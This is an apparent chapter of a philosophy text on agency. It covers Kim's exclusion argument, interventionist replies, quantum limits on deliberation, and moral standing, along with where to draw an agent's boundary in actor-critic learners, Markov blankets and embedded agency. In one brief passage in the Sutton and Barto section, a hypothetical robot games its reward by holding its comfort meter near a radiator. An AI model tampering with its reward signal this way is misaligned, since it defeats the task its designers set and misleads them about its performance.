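Dennett came to think his original picture was too tidy. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he writes that he has changed his mind about how to deal with the little man, whom he had once replaced with a committee. Gizmodo reports that he now stresses that neurons act to preserve themselves, and quotes his description of the brain as "more like anarchy with some elements of democracy". Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that on this newer view, dividing a person into simpler parts may not produce the same hierarchy as building up from neurons. The brain may therefore contain no separate part matching the box marked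 "predictor" in a theorist's diagram. The explanation is still not circular, because a cell can compete to stay alive without imagining what its firing will lead to.

### Does the plan do anything?

Suppose the method succeeds completely and someone explains how a robot's parts produce both its plan and its movements. The plan itself then seems to play no part in causing the movements. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the *exclusion argument* in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and other works. The argument can be applied to a household robot that plans to cool a room by opening a window.

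1. The plan is not the same thing as the state of the robot's parts, because different parts could hold the same plan.
2. The plan depends entirely on the parts, and could not be different unless they were different too.
3. The state of the parts is enough to cause the arm to move.
4. If one cause is enough for an event, the event has no second, separate cause, except in cases like that of two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment.
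5. The plan and the parts are not like two independent bullets.
6. Therefore the plan does not cause the arm to move.

On this view the robot still plans, but its plan does not help to produce its actions, just as a steam engine's whistle is produced by the engine but does not help to pull the train. Premise 1 of the argument against the thermostat would then fail, because no agent could select its actions by what they would bring about.

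But the same argument may also imply that neurons cause nothing, since a neuron depends on its molecules just as a plan depends on neurons. Block raised this objection in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003). Kim holds that organized wholes can have causal powers of their own. For example, a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can.

The same answer can be given for plans if a plan is just the parts organized in a certain way. Kim accepted something close to this in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), where he argued that we can define beliefs and intentions by what they do and then identify each instance with the physical state that does it. Step 1 fails for such states, so the exclusion argument no longer applies to them. He thought that the felt qualities of experience resist this treatment, so on his view the argument threatens experience more than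 agency.

### Changing the goal or changing the parts

James Woodward and Christian List defend plans as causes without identifying them with particular states of the parts. They ask what would have happened if someone had intervened to change the supposed cause. Woodward takes this approach in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), and List and Peter Menzies take a related one in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009).

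Suppose the robot stores its goal in 100 units. If more than 50 of them fire, it tries to make the room cooler. Otherwise, it tries to make the room warmer. The room is 26 degrees, the air outside is 18 degrees, and 80 units are firing. The robot predicts that opening the window will cool the room.

| Intervention | Units firing | Goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | cooler | opens the window |
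| Silence any 10 of the 80 | 70 | cooler | opens the window |
| Make a different set of 80 fire | 80 | cooler | opens the window |
| Silence any 40 of the 80 | 40 | warmer | leaves it shut |

There are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose which 80 units fire, and the robot opens the window in every case. The actual pattern was enough to open the window, but with a slightly different one the robot would have had the same goal and still opened it. With a different goal, it would have left the window shut. On List and Menzies's account, the goal therefore made the difference and the exact pattern did not, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion. Woodward makes a similar point about experiments that read a monkey's intended reach from its brain activity, since many detailed firing patterns go with the same intention and reach.

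The result depends on how the robot works. If it stored its goal in a single unit, changing that unit would always change the goal, and the two descriptions would do equally well. Kim also objected that a cause must produce its effect, not just be something the effect depends on, and that only the parts push the arm. That may be a good account of pushing, but premise 1 needs only dependence. If a different forecast would have led an agent to act differently, the agent selects its action by what that action would bring about.

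The robot's forecast sets it apart from a thermostat, and a false weather report could change that forecast without changing the robot's goal. The goal alone does not set it apart, because turning a thermostat's dial also changes what the heater does, while swapping a few atoms in the metal strip does not.

### Steward on matters that the parts leave open

Kim, Woodward and List can all accept that the state of the parts fixes what the robot does. The philosopher Helen Steward thinks that nothing whose behavior is fixed in this way could be an agent. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act is to settle something that was still open until then, such as whether to move, when, or exactly how. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled everything, the agent would have nothing to contribute, so on her view determinism would rule out agency in animals as well as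 people.

For Steward, therefore, Drescher's creature by the cliff is not an agent, however well it plans, because its program fixes every move. Drescher thinks an agent settles a matter if its choice depends on the comparison, while Steward thinks the choice must not have been fixed beforehand.

Steward's requirement amounts to strong emergence, since an animal's parts and their arrangement would not fix what it does. The reply to the thermostat argument needs much less than this, and strong emergence is hard to establish. Physics would have to leave bodily movements open, and not only the behaviour of single particles. Even that would not be enough, because chance could also leave them open, as it would if the robot's parts gave it a 70 per cent chance of opening the window. Steward answers that the whole animal, unlike chance, settles what happens by directing its own parts. Her account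 fits the everyday sense that it is up to us whether to raise an arm now or in a moment. But it still has to explain how a whole directs its parts when their interactions have not already determined the result.

### Parts that hold information nobody can copy

People who want nature to be indeterministic often turn to quantum physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that quantum parts alone could not deliberate. They define an agent as a system that can build a world model, use it to evaluate several actions, and reliably take the best one, which excludes thermostats.

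Such an agent needs copies of its information about the world so that it can test each option against the same information. To compare walking with taking the bus, for example, a person has to apply both options to the same picture of the weather. Similarly, ReaCog has to return its body model to the robot's current posture before each new trial. Ordinary information is easy to copy, but the *no-cloning theorem* shows that no operation can perfectly copy every unknown quantum state.

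A quantum bit can be 0, 1 or a superposition, a combination of the two. Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum operations are linear, so the machine has to turn an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Measurements of the two bits will then always agree. Two real copies would be independent, and measuring them would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each. The machine has therefore not copied the superposition.

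Approximate copying is possible, but the copies get worse as their number grows. The best general method for making *M* copies of a single quantum bit gives each copy a fidelity of

(2*M* + 1) / 3*M*,

where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess averages 0.5. Two copies score 0.83 each, ten score 0.70, and the figure approaches 0.67. An agent with more options to consider would have a poorer picture of the world for each of them.

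Even an unlimited supply of perfect copies would not be enough, because no quantum operation can always select the better action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent wants a bit to be 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it. A measurement of the bit would give 0 three-quarters of the time, so it is better to leave it alone. The agent tries each action on a spare copy and lets the two results control what it does to a third. But the results are superpositions too. They favour leaving the bit alone with a probability of 9/16 and flipping it with a probability of 1/16. Otherwise they are tied, and the agent applies a blend of both actions that gives 0 half the time. Its overall chance of success is

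9/16 × 3/4 + 1/16 × 1/4 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 0.625.

It would have done better, with a chance of 0.75, by leaving the bit alone without deliberating.

These problems disappear if the bits always come in one known set of definite states, such as 0 and 1, because a machine can copy those perfectly. Large objects in constant contact with their surroundings settle into such states, which is why ordinary information is easy to copy. Neurons and transistors can therefore be parts of a planner. A neuron, for example, copies its signal by sending it along many branches.

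The result limits which parts can make up an agent, but it does not rule out a role for quantum effects in thought. Quantum chance could influence a decision after the agent has compared its options. Adlam and colleagues point out that the philosopher Robert Kane, who uses quantum chance to defend free will, has it operating throughout a difficult deliberation. He would have to explain how the agent can keep making new copies of its world model while this happens.

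### Agency and moral standing

A being has moral standing if we owe it consideration for its own sake. Kantian philosophers ground this standing in rational agency, so for them, whether a system built from simple parts has standing depends on whether those parts can form an agent. On their view, if Searle is right that no program has intentions, no computer has standing simply because of the program it runs, but if he is wrong, a future computer might.

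Most of these philosophers would not consider planning alone enough. Kant required the ability to govern one's conduct by principles, and the Sokoban network cannot evaluate whether pushing boxes is worth doing. By Kant's standard, switching it off halfway through a puzzle does not wrong it.

Other philosophers, such as Peter Singer, ground moral standing in the capacity to suffer and enjoy. On this view, a newborn baby has moral standing because it can feel pain, even though it plans nothing, while a robot that plans well but feels nothing has none. Block's doubt about experience therefore matters far more to these philosophers than any account of how switches can compare actions. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, leave both possibilities open and treat consciousness and robust agency as separate routes by which an AI system might come to matter morally.

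Imagination can still matter to those who care only about experience, because it changes what a being can suffer from. A dog that recognizes the road to the vet and pictures what happens there may be miserable for the whole drive, while an animal that could feel but not imagine would suffer only when the needle went in.

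## One learning program and several possible boundaries

To decide whether a robot has intentions or moral standing, we have to say what "the robot" refers to. It could be the whole machine or only the program that chooses its movements. A *boundary* divides a process into an agent and its environment, and we can draw one in several places even in a simple learning program.

The two main parts of an *actor-critic* program are the *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor*, which chooses an action. Suppose such a program decides each winter morning whether a household robot should keep the bedroom window open or shut. A meter in the robot then rates the room's comfort from 0 to 10, and this rating is the reward. An open window earns 2 and a shut one earns 6, but the critic initially predicts 5 for "open" and 4 for "shut".

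1. The actor compares 5 with 4 and sends the command "open".
2. The reward is 2, which is 3 less than the critic predicted.
3. The critic moves its prediction for "open" halfway towards the result, from 5 to 3.5.
4. The next morning, the actor compares 3.5 with 4 and sends "shut". The reward is 6, so the prediction for "shut" rises from 4 to 5.

From then on, the robot keeps the window shut. What it observes, does and aims at depends on where we draw the boundary.

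| Boundary around | Observation | Action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actor | the critic's predictions | choosing "open" or "shut" | a high prediction |
| the actor and the critic | sensor readings and rewards | sending a command to the arm | reward |
| the robot's body | heat, light and sound | moving the window | a comfortable room |
| the whole training process | results from many mornings | giving the robot a policy | a robot that earns high rewards |

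Poole and Mackworth's textbook uses the third boundary in *Agents Situated in Environments*, where a robot is a computer coupled to physical sensors and actuators. A later edition separates commands from actions. In the example in *Agents and Environments*, a program sends a command to buy 12 rolls of paper, but the shop may have run out. Similarly, if the window sticks, the actor-critic pair has still sent its command, but the robot has not moved the window.

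Where we draw the boundary also affects whether the system is a planner. The actor only picks the larger of two numbers, which a threshold unit could do, and the critic only turns its input into predictions. Together they predict the result of each action and choose an action by comparing the predictions. Each prediction is a single number, like those of the chess network that does not search, so this is a very limited kind of imagination. Many actor-critic programs lack even that, because their critic only evaluates actions the actor has already taken, and engineers discard it after training.

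### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues apply their test, which checks whether a policy adapts when actions have different effects, to a simple actor-critic program. They describe the critic's output as a list *Q* with one prediction for each action. If the actor takes action *A*, the prediction for it is *Y = Q(A)*. The actor's goal is a high *Y*. The critic's goal is a prediction close to the actual reward *R*, so its score is

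*W* = −(*R* − *Y*)².

On the robot's first morning, the critic predicts 5 and the reward is 2, so *W* is −9. With the corrected prediction of 3.5, *W* would have been −2.25.

Suppose that spring arrives and an open window now makes the room more comfortable. If the robot tries opening the window again, the critic learns this, and the actor then follows the new predictions. But if an experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor behaves as before, whatever happens in the room. Because the critic adapts to the room and the actor adapts only to the critic, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals.

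Kenton and colleagues find only one agent if they leave out the predictions and record just the action, the state of the room and the reward. In this description, the policy for choosing actions does respond to changes in the room, and its goal is the reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate, though this one has less detail.

In the detailed description, neither agent has reward as its goal. High but false predictions would satisfy the actor's goal, and accurate predictions of a freezing bedroom would satisfy the critic's. The pursuit of comfort comes from connecting the two, so it is weakly emergent.

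Some ways of counting agents are still mistaken. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised one apparently reasonable model as a problem for this kind of analysis. It treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary link in a chain of causes. Since the critic aims only at accurate predictions, a safety researcher using this model would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the room. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake but can lead to others. When a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

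### What the agent cannot change

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, draws the boundary so that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside the agent (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes.

The rule is about what an agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find its task difficult, just as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

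Even the machinery that computes the reward is outside the agent, although it may be inside the robot's casing. The reward defines the task, and a program that could set its own reward to 10 would have nothing to learn about windows. The robot could still influence the reward in unwanted ways, for example by holding its meter near a radiator to get a better rating. This is an unintended way to change the environment if we use Sutton and Barto's boundary, but the robot is interfering with itself if we draw the boundary around its body.

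One of their examples bears on the argument against the thermostat. A learning program manages a vat of bacteria that produce a useful chemical. It chooses target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level control systems run the heaters and motors to reach them. The temperature controller is in effect a thermostat, and it belongs to the learner's environment, consistent with step 5 of the argument. But this depends on which actions the engineers give the program. If they let it set the heater's power directly, it does the controller's job itself, and that job becomes part of the agent.

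Sutton and Barto accept this flexibility. They say one robot can contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions can be part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether the driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

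Their rule cannot settle that question by itself, because applying it strictly leaves very little inside the agent. The actor cannot set the critic's predictions arbitrarily, so the critic is outside the actor. Neither part can set how fast the critic learns, so the learning procedure is outside too. Engineers normally decide which choices they want the program to learn and put the boundary around those instead.

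### After training stops

Boundaries in time also matter. Suppose that by the end of winter, the critic predicts 6 for "shut" and 3.5 for "open". Someone then rewires the arm so that each command does the opposite. "Shut" now opens the window and earns 2. If the program is still learning, its prediction for "shut" drops from 6 to 4 on the first morning and to 3 on the second. On the third morning, the actor sends "open", which shuts the window.

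If the engineers have switched off learning, the predictions stay at 6 and 3.5, and the robot opens the window every morning. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent but the process that trained it is, because training with the rewired arm would have produced a different policy.

The frozen program still predicts a reward for each action and compares those predictions to choose what to do, as it did before it was frozen. So it can meet premise 1's requirement in a minimal way and still fail the adaptation test. Without learning, its predictions are useful only as long as they remain true. The same applies to Drescher's creature by the cliff if nobody can update its model.

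Some networks can adapt while their weights stay fixed. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network on many versions of a gambling task in which the choices had different odds. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new versions. It tried the options and came to favour the better one, because its stored state recorded the results. A language model can do something similar when a user tells it that two commands have swapped meanings.

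Whether such a network passes the adaptation test depends on what counts as a trial, because Kenton and colleagues define a policy as something that can change only between trials. If each morning is a trial, the network would change its policy after a few bad results. If the whole winter is one trial, the network follows a single fixed policy of trying both commands and then using the better one. To find out whether that broader policy can change, an experimenter would have to make a wiring change outside the range of the network's training.

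### Statistical boundaries

If a boundary depends on the task or timescale someone chooses, a method for finding boundaries in the system itself would be useful. Supporters of Friston's free energy principle have proposed one that uses *Markov blankets*, a tool Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about networks of uncertain facts.

The tool relies on *conditional independence*. Two variables *A* and *B* are conditionally independent given a third, *C*, if

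P(*A* and *B*, given *C*) = P(*A*, given *C*) × P(*B*, given *C*).

In other words, someone who already knows *C* learns nothing more about *A* from finding out *B*. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a burglar alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

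Suppose the alarm rings on 10 per cent of nights. When it rings, Gloria phones 80 per cent of the time and John 90 per cent. When it is silent, Gloria never phones and John phones 20 per cent of the time. The overall chance that John phones is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

If Gloria has phoned, the alarm must have rung, so the chance that John will phone rises to 0.9. But if the owner already knows the alarm rang, the chance that John will phone is 0.9 whether or not Gloria phones. The chance that both phone is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which matches the formula.

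A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that makes everything else irrelevant to it in this way. In a diagram of causes, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. Movement in the house may come from a burglar or a cat and can set off the alarm, so its blanket contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and power surges, which can also set off the alarm. Power surges matter because, if the alarm has rung, learning of a power surge makes movement less likely.

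The actor-critic pair's Markov blanket consists of sensor readings, rewards and commands. Anyone who knew the full history of these signals would learn nothing more about the critic's predictions by inspecting the room. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary "agent" that acts to preserve the evidence for its own existence.

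They acknowledge that this seems to include too much, since it covers even a pair of pendulums that influence each other. They therefore distinguish *mere* from *adaptive* active inference, and only adaptive systems can change how they interact with their surroundings. This extra condition, rather than the blanket, excludes the pendulums. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) describes a blanket as what separates any "thing" from its environment. By that description a stone has a blanket, so having one is not enough to make something an agent.

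We also cannot use blankets to choose among the four boundaries. Kirchhoff and colleagues think blankets nest inside one another, from structures inside a cell to whole organisms and even parts of their surroundings. The actor by itself has a blanket, which includes the critic's predictions, and the robot's body has one too.

### Contour lines and mountains

*Multiscale integration* (2019) states that such boundaries are real features of the world. It says that applying the mathematics amounts to letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries", although scientists can choose which ones to study.

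Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a model with what it represents. Pearl's blankets are part of a model, like contour lines on a map, but Friston's followers treat them as real features of the world. Bruineberg and colleagues call the two versions "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the mathematical success of the first does not justify the second.

They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. Nerve cells in the spine can make the leg kick either because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Since the command and the hammer can both cause the same effect, the hammer is part of the command's Markov blanket, and this method therefore counts it as part of the patient's boundary.

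Someone could fix this by adding the stretched tendon to the diagram, between the hammer and the nerve cells. The tendon then replaces the hammer in the blanket. But the boundary has moved because the modeller added a detail, even though the patient hasn't changed. Further details would move it again, since there is always some cause closer to the brain.

Friston's best-known demonstration involves similar choices. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that gathered into a blob, and found a blanket around the particles in the middle. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, he began by taking the eight most densely connected particles as the interior, counting electrochemical influences as connections but ignoring the other forces in the simulation.

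Mark Sprevak, in a commentary published with the paper, replies that needing such assumptions does not make the result a mere convention. People have to decide how to measure coffee before they can talk about their average consumption, but they don't thereby mistake a description for the thing it describes. Once researchers say which kinds of stability and control interest them, there can be a fact about where the corresponding agents end. Sprevak expects any theory of agency to find several overlapping boundaries.

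In another commentary, Keisuke Suzuki, Katsunori Miyahara and Kengo Miyazono agree that there is a gap between blankets and real boundaries. They explain the gap by arguing that living things make their own boundaries, as a cell makes its membrane, and a blanket can at most match the result of that process. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reject the sharp division between useful tools and claims about reality and argue for a continuum. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

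Sprevak's reply seems right as far as it goes. The hammer example shows that the mathematics does not determine which variables to use, but not that every choice is equally good. A model that puts a doctor's hammer on the patient's boundary is poor for most purposes. But accepting this means accepting that the modeller's purpose helps to determine the boundary, which the stronger claims for Markov blankets were supposed to avoid.

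### Relative, like velocity

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this dependence from boundaries to agency as a whole. It starts from a four-condition version of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition and argues that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. It calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

- **A boundary.** A learning program's boundary might include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as its best policy can change accordingly.
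- **Being the source of its actions.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, falling seems to be something that happens to the wall. But as Kenton and colleagues' thermometer showed, whether a causal model contains a decision depends on its variables.
- **A goal.** We can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that assigns zero to every outcome fits all behaviour, because no action does worse than any other. Some further principle has to rule out empty goals.
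- **Adaptation.** A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense. In another sense it never does, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame, and they call the choices in that frame arbitrary. But a measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Once we pick a frame, a measurement settles the answer, and we can convert between frames by adding or subtracting 30. Some quantities, such as how fast she is approaching another passenger, don't depend on the frame.

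Like velocity, agency can be determined once we choose a frame, which here means a set of variables and a length of trial. An experiment can then settle whether a policy adapts. Some facts are also the same in every frame, such as the frozen program sending "shut" every morning after the rewiring.

The comparison is weakest when we convert between frames. We can turn the two-agent description of the actor-critic program into the one-agent description by leaving out the predictions, but the one-agent description doesn't contain enough information to go back. Abel and colleagues leave a precise mathematical definition of frames for later work, so there is no general conversion rule like the one for velocity.

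Their argument shows that some choice of frame is necessary and that in many cases two plausible choices lead to different verdicts, but not that this happens in every case. A person who hears that the commands have swapped will change what she does. Someone could still deny that she adapts by treating everything she has ever heard as one long input to a fixed rule, but by that reasoning nothing adapts. That frame cannot distinguish a person from a frozen program, so it is a bad choice if we want to study that difference.

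Abel and colleagues leave open the question of how to choose a frame. They suggest that one could turn Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for selecting the frame that predicts or explains the most. Experiments like the one with the rewired arm can also help narrow down a system's goals.

### A room that controls its thermostat

An even more radical change is to swap the agent and its environment. We normally say that a thermostat controls a room, but we can also say that the room controls the thermostat by keeping the metal strip close to the point where it just touches the contact. If someone turns up the dial, the strip touches the contact, and the room warms until it has bent the strip away again. When we treat the room as the agent, the heat it receives is its observation and its temperature is its action.

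This description is accurate because the loop reduces a difference between the two sides, but the sides have different roles. Turning the dial up by 2 degrees makes the room settle about 2 degrees higher, whereas a 10-degree change in the weather, within the heater's capacity, leaves both the dial and the average room temperature almost unchanged. The reference value is therefore in the thermostat, and either description has to include that fact. Swapping the roles also does not make either side a planner, because neither the thermostat nor the room contains a forecast of the effects of its "actions".

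### A notebook as part of a mind

A boundary can also extend beyond the body. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. For instance, a blind person feeling the pavement with a cane notices the kerb at the cane's tip.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a stronger claim with the story of Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

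Clark sets conditions for counting an external object as part of someone's mind, so not every street sign would qualify. As Suzuki and his co-authors summarize them, the notebook has to be reliably available, regularly used and easy to consult, and Otto has to trust its contents more or less automatically. They add that Otto meets these conditions only because he has practised using the notebook until it became a habit.

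Otto can write any address he likes in the notebook, but neither he nor Inga can choose what to remember. Sutton and Barto's rule therefore puts biological memory outside the agent but gives no reason to put the notebook there.

The example matters for the reply to the thermostat argument because a notebook, unlike a thermostat, does not even react. If Otto plans his route with a map drawn in the notebook, the map helps to represent where a left turn would take him, and redrawing it would change the route he chose. Even if the planning happens in Otto's head and the map is only an input, the map could still be part of the agent. The robot's actor also receives the critic's predictions as an input, and we had good reason to count the actor and critic together.

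### An agent made of the same stuff as its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant go further in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and question whether real agents have clean boundaries. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials, and has no fixed channels for observing or affecting it.

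Much of the theory of rational choice describes agents like Alexei. The best-known example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI could not be part of any of those environments.

Even imagining an alternative action is difficult for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a program that can take either $5 or $10 and has access to its own code. It searches for a proof about what each choice would earn. If it proves that taking the $5 would earn $5 and taking the $10 would earn nothing, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

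The program can prove "if I take the 10, I get nothing." In logic, this statement is automatically true if the program does not take the 10. A proof of the statement would make the program take the 5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the 5.

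Drescher's "would be-if" relation has to avoid this trap. ReaCog avoids it because its search network supplies a possible step and its body model works out what follows, without trying to deduce what ReaCog will do. In effect, the planner treats its own action as something it can vary from outside the scene it predicts. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes this kind of boundary as part of "the map, not the territory", and notes that people kept acting after they discovered that they consist of atoms. A planner can therefore depend on a boundary in its own model even if there is no such boundary in physics.

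Such a boundary can still be in the wrong place. Suppose two identical robots run the same program in identical rooms, and each must decide whether to switch on a heater. One heater is fine, but two will blow the building's fuse. A robot that counts only its own arm's movement as its action may assume that the other heater will stay off. The other robot, running the same program, will then assume the same, so both heaters come on and the fuse blows.
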